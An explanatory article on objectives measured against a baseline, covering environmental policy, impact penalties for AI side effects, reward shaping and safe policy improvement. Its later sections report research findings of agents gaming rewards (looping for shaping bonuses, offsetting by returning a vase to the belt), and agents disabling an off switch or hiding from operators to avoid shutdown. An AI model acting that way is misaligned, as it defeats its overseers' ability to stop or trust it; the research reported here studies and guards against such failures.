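# Objectives stated as improvements, and the choice of a baseline

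## What does it mean to aim at "better than now"?

An improvement objective scores an outcome by how much better or worse it is than a reference, called the *baseline*. The baseline may be the state of the world on some date, a forecast of what would have happened anyway, or the behaviour of an earlier system. Improvement objectives are common. Environmental law forbids the deterioration of rivers, economists look for reforms that leave nobody worse off, and one branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to build systems that finish a task without damaging their surroundings. Two people can share such an objective and agree completely about what happened, but still disagree about whether the outcome is an improvement because they started from different baselines.

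Suppose a lake has a water-quality index that runs from 0 to 100. The objective "keep the index at 80" sets a level, which an inspector can check on any day with one measurement, without knowing the lake's past. The inspector needs a second number to compare with that measurement if the objective is "make the lake better", because this sets only a direction.

The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2000), the Water Framework Directive, sets both kinds of objective for the same lakes. Member states must aim for "good surface water status" within 15 years of the directive's entry into force, which is a level, and must also prevent the lakes' status from deteriorating, which is a direction. In 2026 the European Union added a definition under which status deteriorates if at least one quality element falls by a class, even if the lake's overall class stays the same, or if an element already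 in the lowest class gets any worse.

That settles how large a fall has to be, but not the starting point it is measured from. In England, which kept the directive's requirements in domestic law after Brexit, the guidance document *River basin planning process overview* (2023) defines the baseline as the status reported in the current river basin management plans. For the planning cycle from 2022 to 2027, regulators must consider the 2015 plans as well as the 2021 ones, so a lake that dropped a class between the two is not simply assessed against its lower status. Many policies are less specific. In *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy*, Maron, Brownlie and colleagues (2018) found that countries and organisations often adopt "no net loss" goals without a clear reference scenario, which leaves it unclear what losses should be measured against.

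### Why people choose a direction

Aiming at "better than now" is attractive because nobody has to describe the ideal state. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends this approach for questions of justice. According to Bénicourt's (2010) review *Unlocatable Justice*, Sen sees no reason why judging one option better than another should require reference to a third that is best of all. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help in comparing Kilimanjaro with McKinley. Kamm's *Sen on Justice and Rights* reports a similar example, in which a viewer ranks a Picasso against a Van Gogh without any idea of the perfect picture.

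Bénicourt replies with the good point that mountains are easy to compare because everyone accepts height as the standard, whereas disputes about justice are partly about the standard itself. The same applies to the lake. If its managers drop the target of 80, they avoid an argument about how clean a lake ought to be, but they still need the index, and somebody had to decide how to weigh clear water against healthy fish in it.

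Designers of AI systems are in much the same position. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide what a designer wants into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. The first part is fairly easy to write down, but the second would have to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. Because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, a penalty on large changes can roughly approximate the second part.

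Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, described this on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment", in which the designer tries to capture a general rule about what people do not want, without the harder job of specifying what they do want. She also doubted that a useful measure of impact could ignore human preferences. Whether a robot does damage by knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool depends on whether somebody cared about that particular water. So here too the designer needs a standard for judging outcomes more than a description of the ideal one.

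### The lake after four years

Suppose the lake's index is 60 and falls 5 points a year if nobody intervenes. A treatment system adds 3 points a year, so the index falls by only 2 points a year.

| Year | Actual index | Index if the system had never acted | Index if the system had idled in this year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 56 | 50 | 53 |
| 3 | 54 | 45 | 51 |
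| 4 | 52 | 40 | 49 |

After four years the index is 52, which is 8 points below its starting value and 12 points above the inaction baseline, the level it would now be at if the system had done nothing since the start. Each year's treatment leaves the lake 3 points higher than it would have been if the system had done nothing that year.

The last two comparisons agree, since four gains of 3 make 12, but only because the effects here are immediate and additive. If the lake instead lost a tenth of its current index each year, part of each gain would disappear in later years. The lake would then end about 10.3 points above the inaction baseline, although the yearly gains over idling would still sum to 12. If the treatment took a year to work, a comparison at the end of each year would show no gain from that year's treatment.

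Conservation has real cases of this shape. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, modelled biodiversity offsets, schemes that compensate for habitat lost to development by creating or restoring habitat elsewhere. They ran a general model over 100 years and then a simulation of native grassland near Melbourne. Against a fixed starting point, offsets were less likely to achieve no net loss where biodiversity was declining than where it was stable or growing. Against a forecast of the same region without development, they could achieve it *only* where biodiversity was declining. In the general model an offset site holds its value, which is a gain only if the land would otherwise have lost value. (The authors reserve the word "baseline" for the fixed starting point and call the forecast a "counterfactual"; here "baseline"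 covers both.)

Comparing the lake with the level of 80 shows that it is 28 points short, but not whether the treatment helped. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar criticism of theoretical work on AI systems whose goals do not match what people want. Such work often compares a system with the best possible one, but a system can fall far short of the best and still do good. They draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the *baseline value*, which is the total reward, according to the designer's true preferences, expected if nobody deploys the system. The lake's system is beneficial by that test.

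The baseline separates better outcomes from worse ones but doesn't measure how bad an outcome is. If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome falls below the baseline but is not a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second, much lower reference value, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They grade a bad outcome by how far it falls from the baseline towards this second value.

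### Reward minus a penalty for change

Research on side effects uses the baseline differently, to restrain an agent (the system that chooses what to do) while it does some other job. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given step, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or odds over several actions, for each state. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, and training pushes it towards policies that collect more. One of the actions is the *no-op*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The no-op is usually easy to identify in toy environments, but in the real world, as Krakovna said on AXRP, "doing nothing is not so well defined."

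Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version of the scheme: give the AI an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, and subtract a weighted penalty for its impact on the world. They wanted the goal's score to have an upper limit and the penalty to have none, so that the AI could not buy a huge impact with a huge success. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the parts of the penalty. At each step $t$ the agent receives

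$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the actual state, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward for the task, $s'_t$ the baseline state, $d$ the deviation measure and $\beta$ a weight. The second term is the *impact penalty*.

The weight $\beta$ must be set so that the penalty deters side effects but still allows effects that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a vase and an omelette. The penalty should outweigh the little time an agent saves by walking through a vase as it crosses a room. But making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette no matter how much someone wanted it. Instead of fixing the weight, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recalibrates it during operation and derives formal guarantees on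 the rate of violations.

### Three baselines in symbols

Write $s_t^{(k)}$ for the state in which the world would be at step $t$ if the agent had followed its policy for the first $k$ steps and had taken only no-ops after that. The three baselines are then:

- the starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, the world as it was when the agent began;
- the inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, the world as it would now be had the agent idled throughout;
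- the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the world as it would now be had the agent idled in place of its latest action only.

For the lake in year 4 these are 60, 40 and 49.

The second definition can be read in two ways. Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas interrupts it. Krakovna and colleagues compare with a world in which the agent is present but always takes the no-op. Lindner and colleagues note that these baselines can differ, because an agent's mere presence may influence its surroundings.

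Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* and described what each baseline assumes about the world. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way at that point would put it in good order. The stepwise baseline assumes that such processes, including other people's behaviour, keep adjusting to what the agent does. The second assumption is a poor fit for a lake that loses 5 points a year, because the process under way is causing the decline.

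### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Two of the common deviation measures rest on reachability, which expresses how easily an agent in state $x$ could get to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant states count as less reachable. As $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, $R$ approaches the probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$ under the best policy.

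*Unreachability* is the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

*Relative reachability* is the average loss, over all states in the set $S$, in how reachable each one is from the actual state compared with the baseline state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

*Attainable utility* replaces states with a set $G$ of auxiliary reward functions, goals other than the agent's own task, and averages the change in how well the agent could pursue each of them:

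$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \left|V_g(s'_t) - V_g(s_t)\right|$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the largest discounted total of reward $g$ that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards.

An example from Krakovna and colleagues, a room with two vases, shows how the first two measures differ. The room has four states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, and neither intact. Nobody can mend a vase, and the baseline is the room with both intact. With no discounting, unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both, because it can't return to the baseline in either case. Relative reachability is ½ for one vase, since two of the four states are out of reach, and ¾ for both. Under unreachability, an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other.

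The formulas also differ in which changes they penalize. Relative reachability, as written, uses a *truncated* difference, $\max(x, 0)$, so only losses add to the penalty. Attainable utility uses an *absolute* difference, $|x|$, so gains add to it too. A designer can use either difference with either measure. If the baseline is the room with only the first vase intact and the agent has left only the second intact, the agent has lost one reachable state and gained another. Relative reachability is then ¼ with the truncated difference and ½ with the absolute one.

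Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, because the agent might otherwise avoid shutdown. Suppose that idling would lead the agent's operators to switch it off. If the agent hides from them, it becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal than it would be when off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on all change can also obstruct change that people want. By contrast, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative effects only. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "do not make things worse" than a penalty on all change, which amounts to "leave things as they would have been".

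The lake shows how far apart the two can be. With the index as the only thing that matters, the penalties for year 4, before weighting, are:

| Baseline | Index in the baseline state | Truncated penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Inaction | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Stepwise inaction | 49 | 0 | 3 |

With the starting-state baseline, the treatment system receives a penalty of 8 for a decline that it slowed. With the inaction baseline and absolute differences, the penalty is 12, all for points that the treatment saved.

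## When does the choice of baseline change what an agent does?

The choice of baseline often makes no difference to what an agent does. Suppose the lake's managers have three plans, which would leave the index at 40, 52 or 58 after four years. The plans score −20, −8 and −2 against the starting value of 60, and 0, 12 and 18 against the inaction baseline of 40. The managers might call the middle plan a failure against the starting value and a success against the inaction baseline, but the third plan scores highest against both. If $V(x)$ is the value of option $x$, and $b$ is a number that the choice cannot affect, then the option with the highest $V(x) - b$ is also the option with the highest $V(x)$.

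Uncertainty about the baseline doesn't change this if the agent maximises expected improvement, the probability-weighted average over the possible cases. Expected improvement is $\mathbb{E}[V(x)] - \mathbb{E}[b]$, and $\mathbb{E}[b]$ is the same for every option. Two managers who disagree about how far the untreated lake would have sunk can therefore still agree on the best plan.

A baseline subtracted at every step can also change what an agent does if the agent controls the number of steps. Suppose a task gives 2 points a step until the agent ends it. With a baseline of 1 point a step, each further step adds 1 to the total, so the agent should carry on. If the baseline is 3, each step subtracts 1 from the total, and the agent should finish at once.

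### Step-by-step improvements

An agent might instead earn a reward each year for that year's change. The sum of these rewards *telescopes*, meaning that every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final value minus the initial value.

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\bigr)=V(s_T)-V(s_0)$$

The treated lake changes by −2 in each of four years, for a total of −8, which is its final level minus its starting level (52 − 60). Since the agent cannot affect the starting level, rewarding every improvement and penalizing every decline is equivalent to rewarding the final level.

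That differs from rewarding the level in every year. A lake that stood at 80 for three years and then fell to 52 would also score −8, although people would have had three good years of swimming. If those years matter, the designer has to reward them separately.

Telescoping also needs an adjustment when later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now usually has the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gain of 3 now followed by a loss of 3 at the next step leaves a profit of 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the form that removes this profit:

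$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before a step, $s'$ is the state after it, and the *potential* $\Phi$ is a function that assigns a number to each state. The discounted sum of these terms is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the potential goes from 5 to 2 and back to 5, the two terms are −3.2 and 2.5, and their discounted sum is −3.2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = −0.95. Staying at 5 for two steps gives the same total, −0.5 − 0.45 = −0.95.

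### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Ng and his co-authors were working on *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra reward to a task to guide the learner. A robot that earns a point only on reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before earning anything, so the designer also rewards it for getting closer. The theorem states that if the extra reward has the form above, the same policies are optimal with and without it. The extra rewards telescope, so shaping changes the value of every policy from a given state $s$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, and cannot change their order. Nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal too, as Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

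The theorem's converse is that no other kind of added reward is safe if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, because any other kind makes a worse policy look best in some environments. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds two conditions from later work. The potential must be bounded if the task never ends, and in tasks that end, designers normally set it to zero in every final state so that the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't favour one ending over another.

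*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, even though the best policy remains the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows why potentials affect learning speed. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. In effect, the potential is a first guess at how good each state is.

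Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much that guess can matter. Their agent saw only a small area around itself and had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a line of lava. With a 7-by-7 view and no shaping, its success rate averaged 56% during training. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised this to 84%. One based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave 45%, not reliably different from no shaping.

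The straight-line potential also made early training more dangerous. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Both potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, where the rule requires them to be zero. Lava is a final state, so stepping into it earned a bonus. The shaping total over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava was never the best choice, but early in training the agent is still responding to the rewards for single steps.

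### Rewards for gains only

The results in which the baseline cancels out depend on subtracting it and then only adding or averaging the differences. They no longer hold if a designer treats gains differently from losses or multiplies several parties' gains together, as in the Nash bargaining product from welfare economics.

Suppose a value repeatedly goes from 5 to 2 and back to 5. If the agent gets a point for each unit gained and loses one for each unit lost, its total for each cycle is −3 + 3 = 0. If only gains count, it gets 3 points per cycle and can repeat the cycle for more. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that, in general, with the bonus $\max(0,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$, any closed loop along which the potential varies gives a total bonus equal to half the combined size of the rises and falls in potential.

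Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

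Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a short row of states. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for a move towards it. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. With no discounting and no time limit, moving back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for a move back, each round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

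Modern learners fail in the same way. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, none of the 20 runs with a gains-only bonus learned its task, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every episode. With the straight-line potential, which gives the same information about distance in its proper form, all ten runs on the easier of the two tasks learned it.

Designers who use language models to write reward functions have reason to check for this. The generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) do not follow the potential form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The paper observes that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer episodes. A bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate endlessly, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

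### Losses that weigh more, and distance in either direction

If losses count more heavily than gains, an agent no longer gains from cycles, but the baseline still matters. Suppose each point lost counts double. One plan for the lake would certainly leave the index at 50, and another would leave it at 42 or 60 with equal odds, an average of 51. The second plan scores higher on average if the baseline is 40 (11 against 10), but the first scores higher if the baseline is 50 (0 against −3).

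- From a baseline of 40, the certain plan scores 10 and the gamble scores 11.
- From a baseline of 60, they score −20 and −18.
- From a baseline of 50, they score 0 and −3.

So the agent chooses the gamble with the first two baselines but not with the third. When every outcome lies on the same side of the baseline, doubling the losses either changes nothing or doubles every value, so the agent still ranks the options by their averages. The extra weight on losses affects the choice only if the baseline falls between the possible outcomes.

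If the agent scores each step separately, the extra weight on losses also discourages temporary setbacks. When losses count double, going from 5 down to 2 and then up to 9 scores −6 + 7 = 1, while going straight from 5 to 7 scores 2, so the agent takes the second path and ends at 7 instead of 9.

A penalty on distance in either direction depends on the baseline even when nothing is uncertain. For the three plans that opened this section, the distances are:

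| Final index | Distance from 40 | Distance from 50 | Distance from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 52 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| 58 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The best plan is different for each baseline, and with a baseline of 40 it is to leave the lake alone. This objective is the absolute penalty from research on side effects, without any reward for the task. The baseline is now the agent's target, so an error in choosing it directly changes what the agent does.

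### "Never worse than" as a constraint

An objective can also treat the baseline as a floor. Suppose the managers want the cheapest plan that leaves the index no lower than the baseline, and that cleaner plans cost more. With a baseline of 40, they do nothing. With 50, they choose the plan that reaches 52, and with 60, no plan qualifies. The floor affects their choice because they are trying to save money. If they wanted the highest index instead, the floor could never lead them to choose a different plan, because the plan with the highest index meets any floor that another plan meets.

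That reasoning assumes the managers know what each plan will do. When they don't, they may want assurance that a new policy is no worse than the old one whichever forecast turns out to be right. The baseline then matters even to someone who cares only about the index.

### Planning for the worst case

For example, a hospital might be thinking of replacing its treatment policy. Its data fit two models of how patients respond, and it cannot tell which is true.

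| Policy | Value under model A | Value under model B | Worst value | Worst improvement over existing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rival | 6 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

A planner who maximises the worst value switches to the rival, which never scores below 3. If the planner instead maximises the worst improvement, it keeps the existing policy, because switching could lower the value by 4 points. Subtracting the baseline would not change the choice of an agent that maximised expected value, whatever odds it gave the two models. With equal odds, for example, it would keep the existing policy, which averages 6 against the rival's 4.5. Subtraction can change a worst-case choice because the baseline is 10 in one model and 2 in the other, which can change which model is the worst case.

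Which planner is right depends on which outcome the hospital most wants to avoid. If a value of 2 would be a disaster, the first planner is right to switch. But if model A is true, switching makes patients worse off by replacing something that worked, which is hard to defend to the people who relied on it. The second planner avoids this risk, but its choice yields a value of 2 if model B is true.

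### Safe policy improvement

The second planner's rule is the basis of *safe policy improvement*, a branch of reinforcement learning that starts from records of an existing policy and looks for a replacement that is at least as good. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, wrote it as

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\,\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)$$

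where $\pi_B$ is the existing policy, $\Xi$ is the set of models that the data allow, and $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\xi$. The bracket is the improvement, or the negative of the *baseline regret*. Keeping the existing policy always scores 0, so the solution scores at least 0 in every model in the set. If the true model is among them, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one.

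An older test accepted a new policy only if its worst value exceeded the existing policy's best value. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a better policy. The new policy scores 11 in one model and −9 in the other, while the existing policy scores 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

A mixture of policies can sometimes guarantee an improvement that no single policy can. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 point under the first model and nothing under the second, and another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of half a point.

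The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. It becomes tractable if the data determine exactly how the existing policy behaves. That policy then has the same value in every model, so it can be treated as a constant, which leaves only ordinary worst-case planning. Petrik and colleagues based an approximate algorithm on this assumption. In a simulated grid and a battery-trading problem, it generally improved on the existing policy more than the alternatives did when data were scarce.

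Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the assumption is very restrictive. If the existing policy sometimes tries every action in every state, the algorithm treats all of its estimates as exact. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy copies the old one's probability of taking that action. SPIBB can change the other probabilities to improve on the old policy. It guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a stated margin.

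"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" tested SPIBB on a 5-by-5 grid in 100,000 runs, each trained on a new dataset. The existing policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning from the data beat the existing policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. Plain worst-case planning did even worse, because it kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, instead of moving it to the goal. The stronger version of SPIBB has no formal guarantee, but even its worst 1% of runs scored higher on average than the existing policy.

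Caution is a disadvantage when the baseline policy is poor. On randomly generated problems with a weak baseline, ordinary learning was safer and performed better than SPIBB on small datasets, because almost any change was an improvement. With a very good baseline, only the two SPIBB methods remained safe.

The guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. For a 25-state grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in Laroche and colleagues' paper gives a threshold of about 8 million observations for each action in each state. In the experiments, the method worked well with thresholds of 10 or 20. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from testing, and the theorem is more useful for explaining the method's design than for guaranteeing its results.

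Recent work still treats the data requirement as a central difficulty. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "substantial" and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the requirement by using known relationships between parts of the environment, so that an observation in one place also informs estimates elsewhere.

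Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, address a different limit of earlier guarantees, which mostly covered fixed datasets and problems small enough to list state by state. Their method learns with neural networks while the agent is acting. It restricts how far each update can change the probability of any action. For instance, one setting would keep every probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. For finite problems, they prove that a sequence of such updates never lowers the policy's value and converges to the best one. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the practical algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods.

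### Baselines that depend on the agent's own acts

*Deep SPI* compares each new policy with the one before it, which the learner's earlier updates produced, so the agent can affect this kind of baseline. If an agent's choices can move $b$ as well as $V$, it can raise $V - b$ by lowering $b$, and maximising improvement may differ from maximising value.

In research on side effects, an agent's actions cannot change the starting-state baseline or the inaction baseline, but with the stepwise baseline, each action helps determine the baseline for the next.

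## What goes wrong when the baseline is the starting state or a world without the agent?

An agent that cannot change its baseline can still lower its penalty by making the world more like the baseline. With the starting-state baseline, the agent may stop changes that it did not cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. With the inaction baseline, it may undo its own work, which they call *offsetting*. In both cases, the penalty depends only on how far the world is from the baseline, not on whether anyone wanted the difference.

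Their example of interference is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, which has nothing to do with the sushi. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a starting-state penalty counts it as damage, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. With the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to do this, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline world too.

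In the example of offsetting, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a one-time reward for taking it off. The baseline is the world where the agent did nothing and the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized at every step for which the vase stays whole. Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and 18 steps remain. Leaving the vase in safety incurs a penalty of 18 points, while putting it back on the belt incurs only the few points that build up before it breaks. The agent keeps its reward either way, so it scores higher by putting the vase back. A lower penalty weight reduces both penalties but doesn't change which is smaller.

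Lindner and colleagues trace this to how designers write rewards. Designers usually reward an event that marks the task as done, such as lifting the vase, and leave out the consequences that made the task worth doing. The lake's treatment system could go wrong in the same way if it were rewarded for each treatment and penalized for any difference from the inaction baseline. After four years, it could cut its penalty from 12 to 0 by letting the lake decline to 40.

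Some offsetting is welcome, such as closing a door that the agent opened on its way out. But Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that undoing old changes can do new harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. For example, if an agent drained a marsh ten years ago and people have since built houses there, the agent would have a reason to restore the marsh, which would flood the houses.

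### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, keeping a table of value estimates. They tested each of the three baselines with each of three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied whether a measure counted only losses or all changes, and whether it discounted states that take longer to reach. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

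The results are averages over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 stands for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour they wanted to avoid. The agent never saw this score.

| Test | Undesired behaviour | Score without a penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | 0.8 | Only unreachability passes | All pass | All pass |
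| Vase | Putting the vase back on the belt | 0.98 | All pass | Most fail | All pass |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner | 0 | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | – | All pass | Two measures fail if they count only losses | No result |

In **Sushi**, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it disturbed the dish, and it usually left the dish alone when there was no penalty. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties lowered the score from 0.8 to 0. Every penalty raised it to nearly 1 with either of the other two baselines.

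Unreachability also passed with the starting-state baseline, but this doesn't show that the measure works. The agent cannot return to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is at its maximum of 1 on both routes and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. The agent behaved much as it would have without a penalty.

**Vase.** The starting-state baseline caused no trouble here, since the vase is intact in the starting state. With the inaction baseline, agents using either discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0. They took the vase off the belt, collected 50 points and put it back.

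Undiscounted measures that counted only losses avoided offsetting. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so it has not lost access to any state and incurs no penalty. Discounting restores the penalty because the broken-vase states are a few steps further away. Counting gains also restores it, because saving the vase opens up states that are out of reach in the baseline world. One version of attainable utility that used discounting and counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that the learning had not converged.

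The Box test is about the deviation measure. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, while a slightly longer path pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it back. Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical.

Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Even after the careful push, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both paths therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, since a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

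In the off-switch world, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables a switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. Turner and colleagues penalised gains to prevent agents from disabling the switch. The result depends on how the designers represent shutdown, and it did not hold in an older test where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of the episode ending.

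Turner and colleagues found interference and offsetting with a different kind of agent, which planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world. With attainable utility and the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. An ordinary learner with no penalty did neither, so the penalties caused the behaviour.

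### Tests since 2019

These experiments are old, and their worlds are only a few squares across. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, found interference in a richer setting, a simulation based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Neural-network agents had to create or remove patterns of cells, and lost points for each cell that differed from its starting state. Some boards contained *spawners*, which produce new life at random. In an otherwise empty area, an agent trained this way would destroy the spawners to stop them from changing the board. Agents trained with the penalty were less safe towards the random patterns than agents trained without it.

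More recent studies have put language models into some of the same gridworlds without comparing baselines. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of each world without explaining its goal. In the box world, GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 on the visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden score, which also counts the damage. In a world with an interruption tile, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden safety score only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect, walked into it and was shut down.

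*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses the box and off-switch worlds. In its box world, the direct route earns only two more visible points than the careful one (45 against 43), but its hidden score is eight points lower (35 against 43). *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adapts an off-switch world to test whether an agent accepts shutdown. These studies measure whether agents cause damage or resist interruption, but the direct evidence on how the baseline affects these behaviours still comes from the work of 2018 and 2019. Designers still rely on the reasoning in that work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, for example, rejects the starting state because it penalises changes the agent did not cause, and the inaction baseline because penalties for a single act can keep accumulating.

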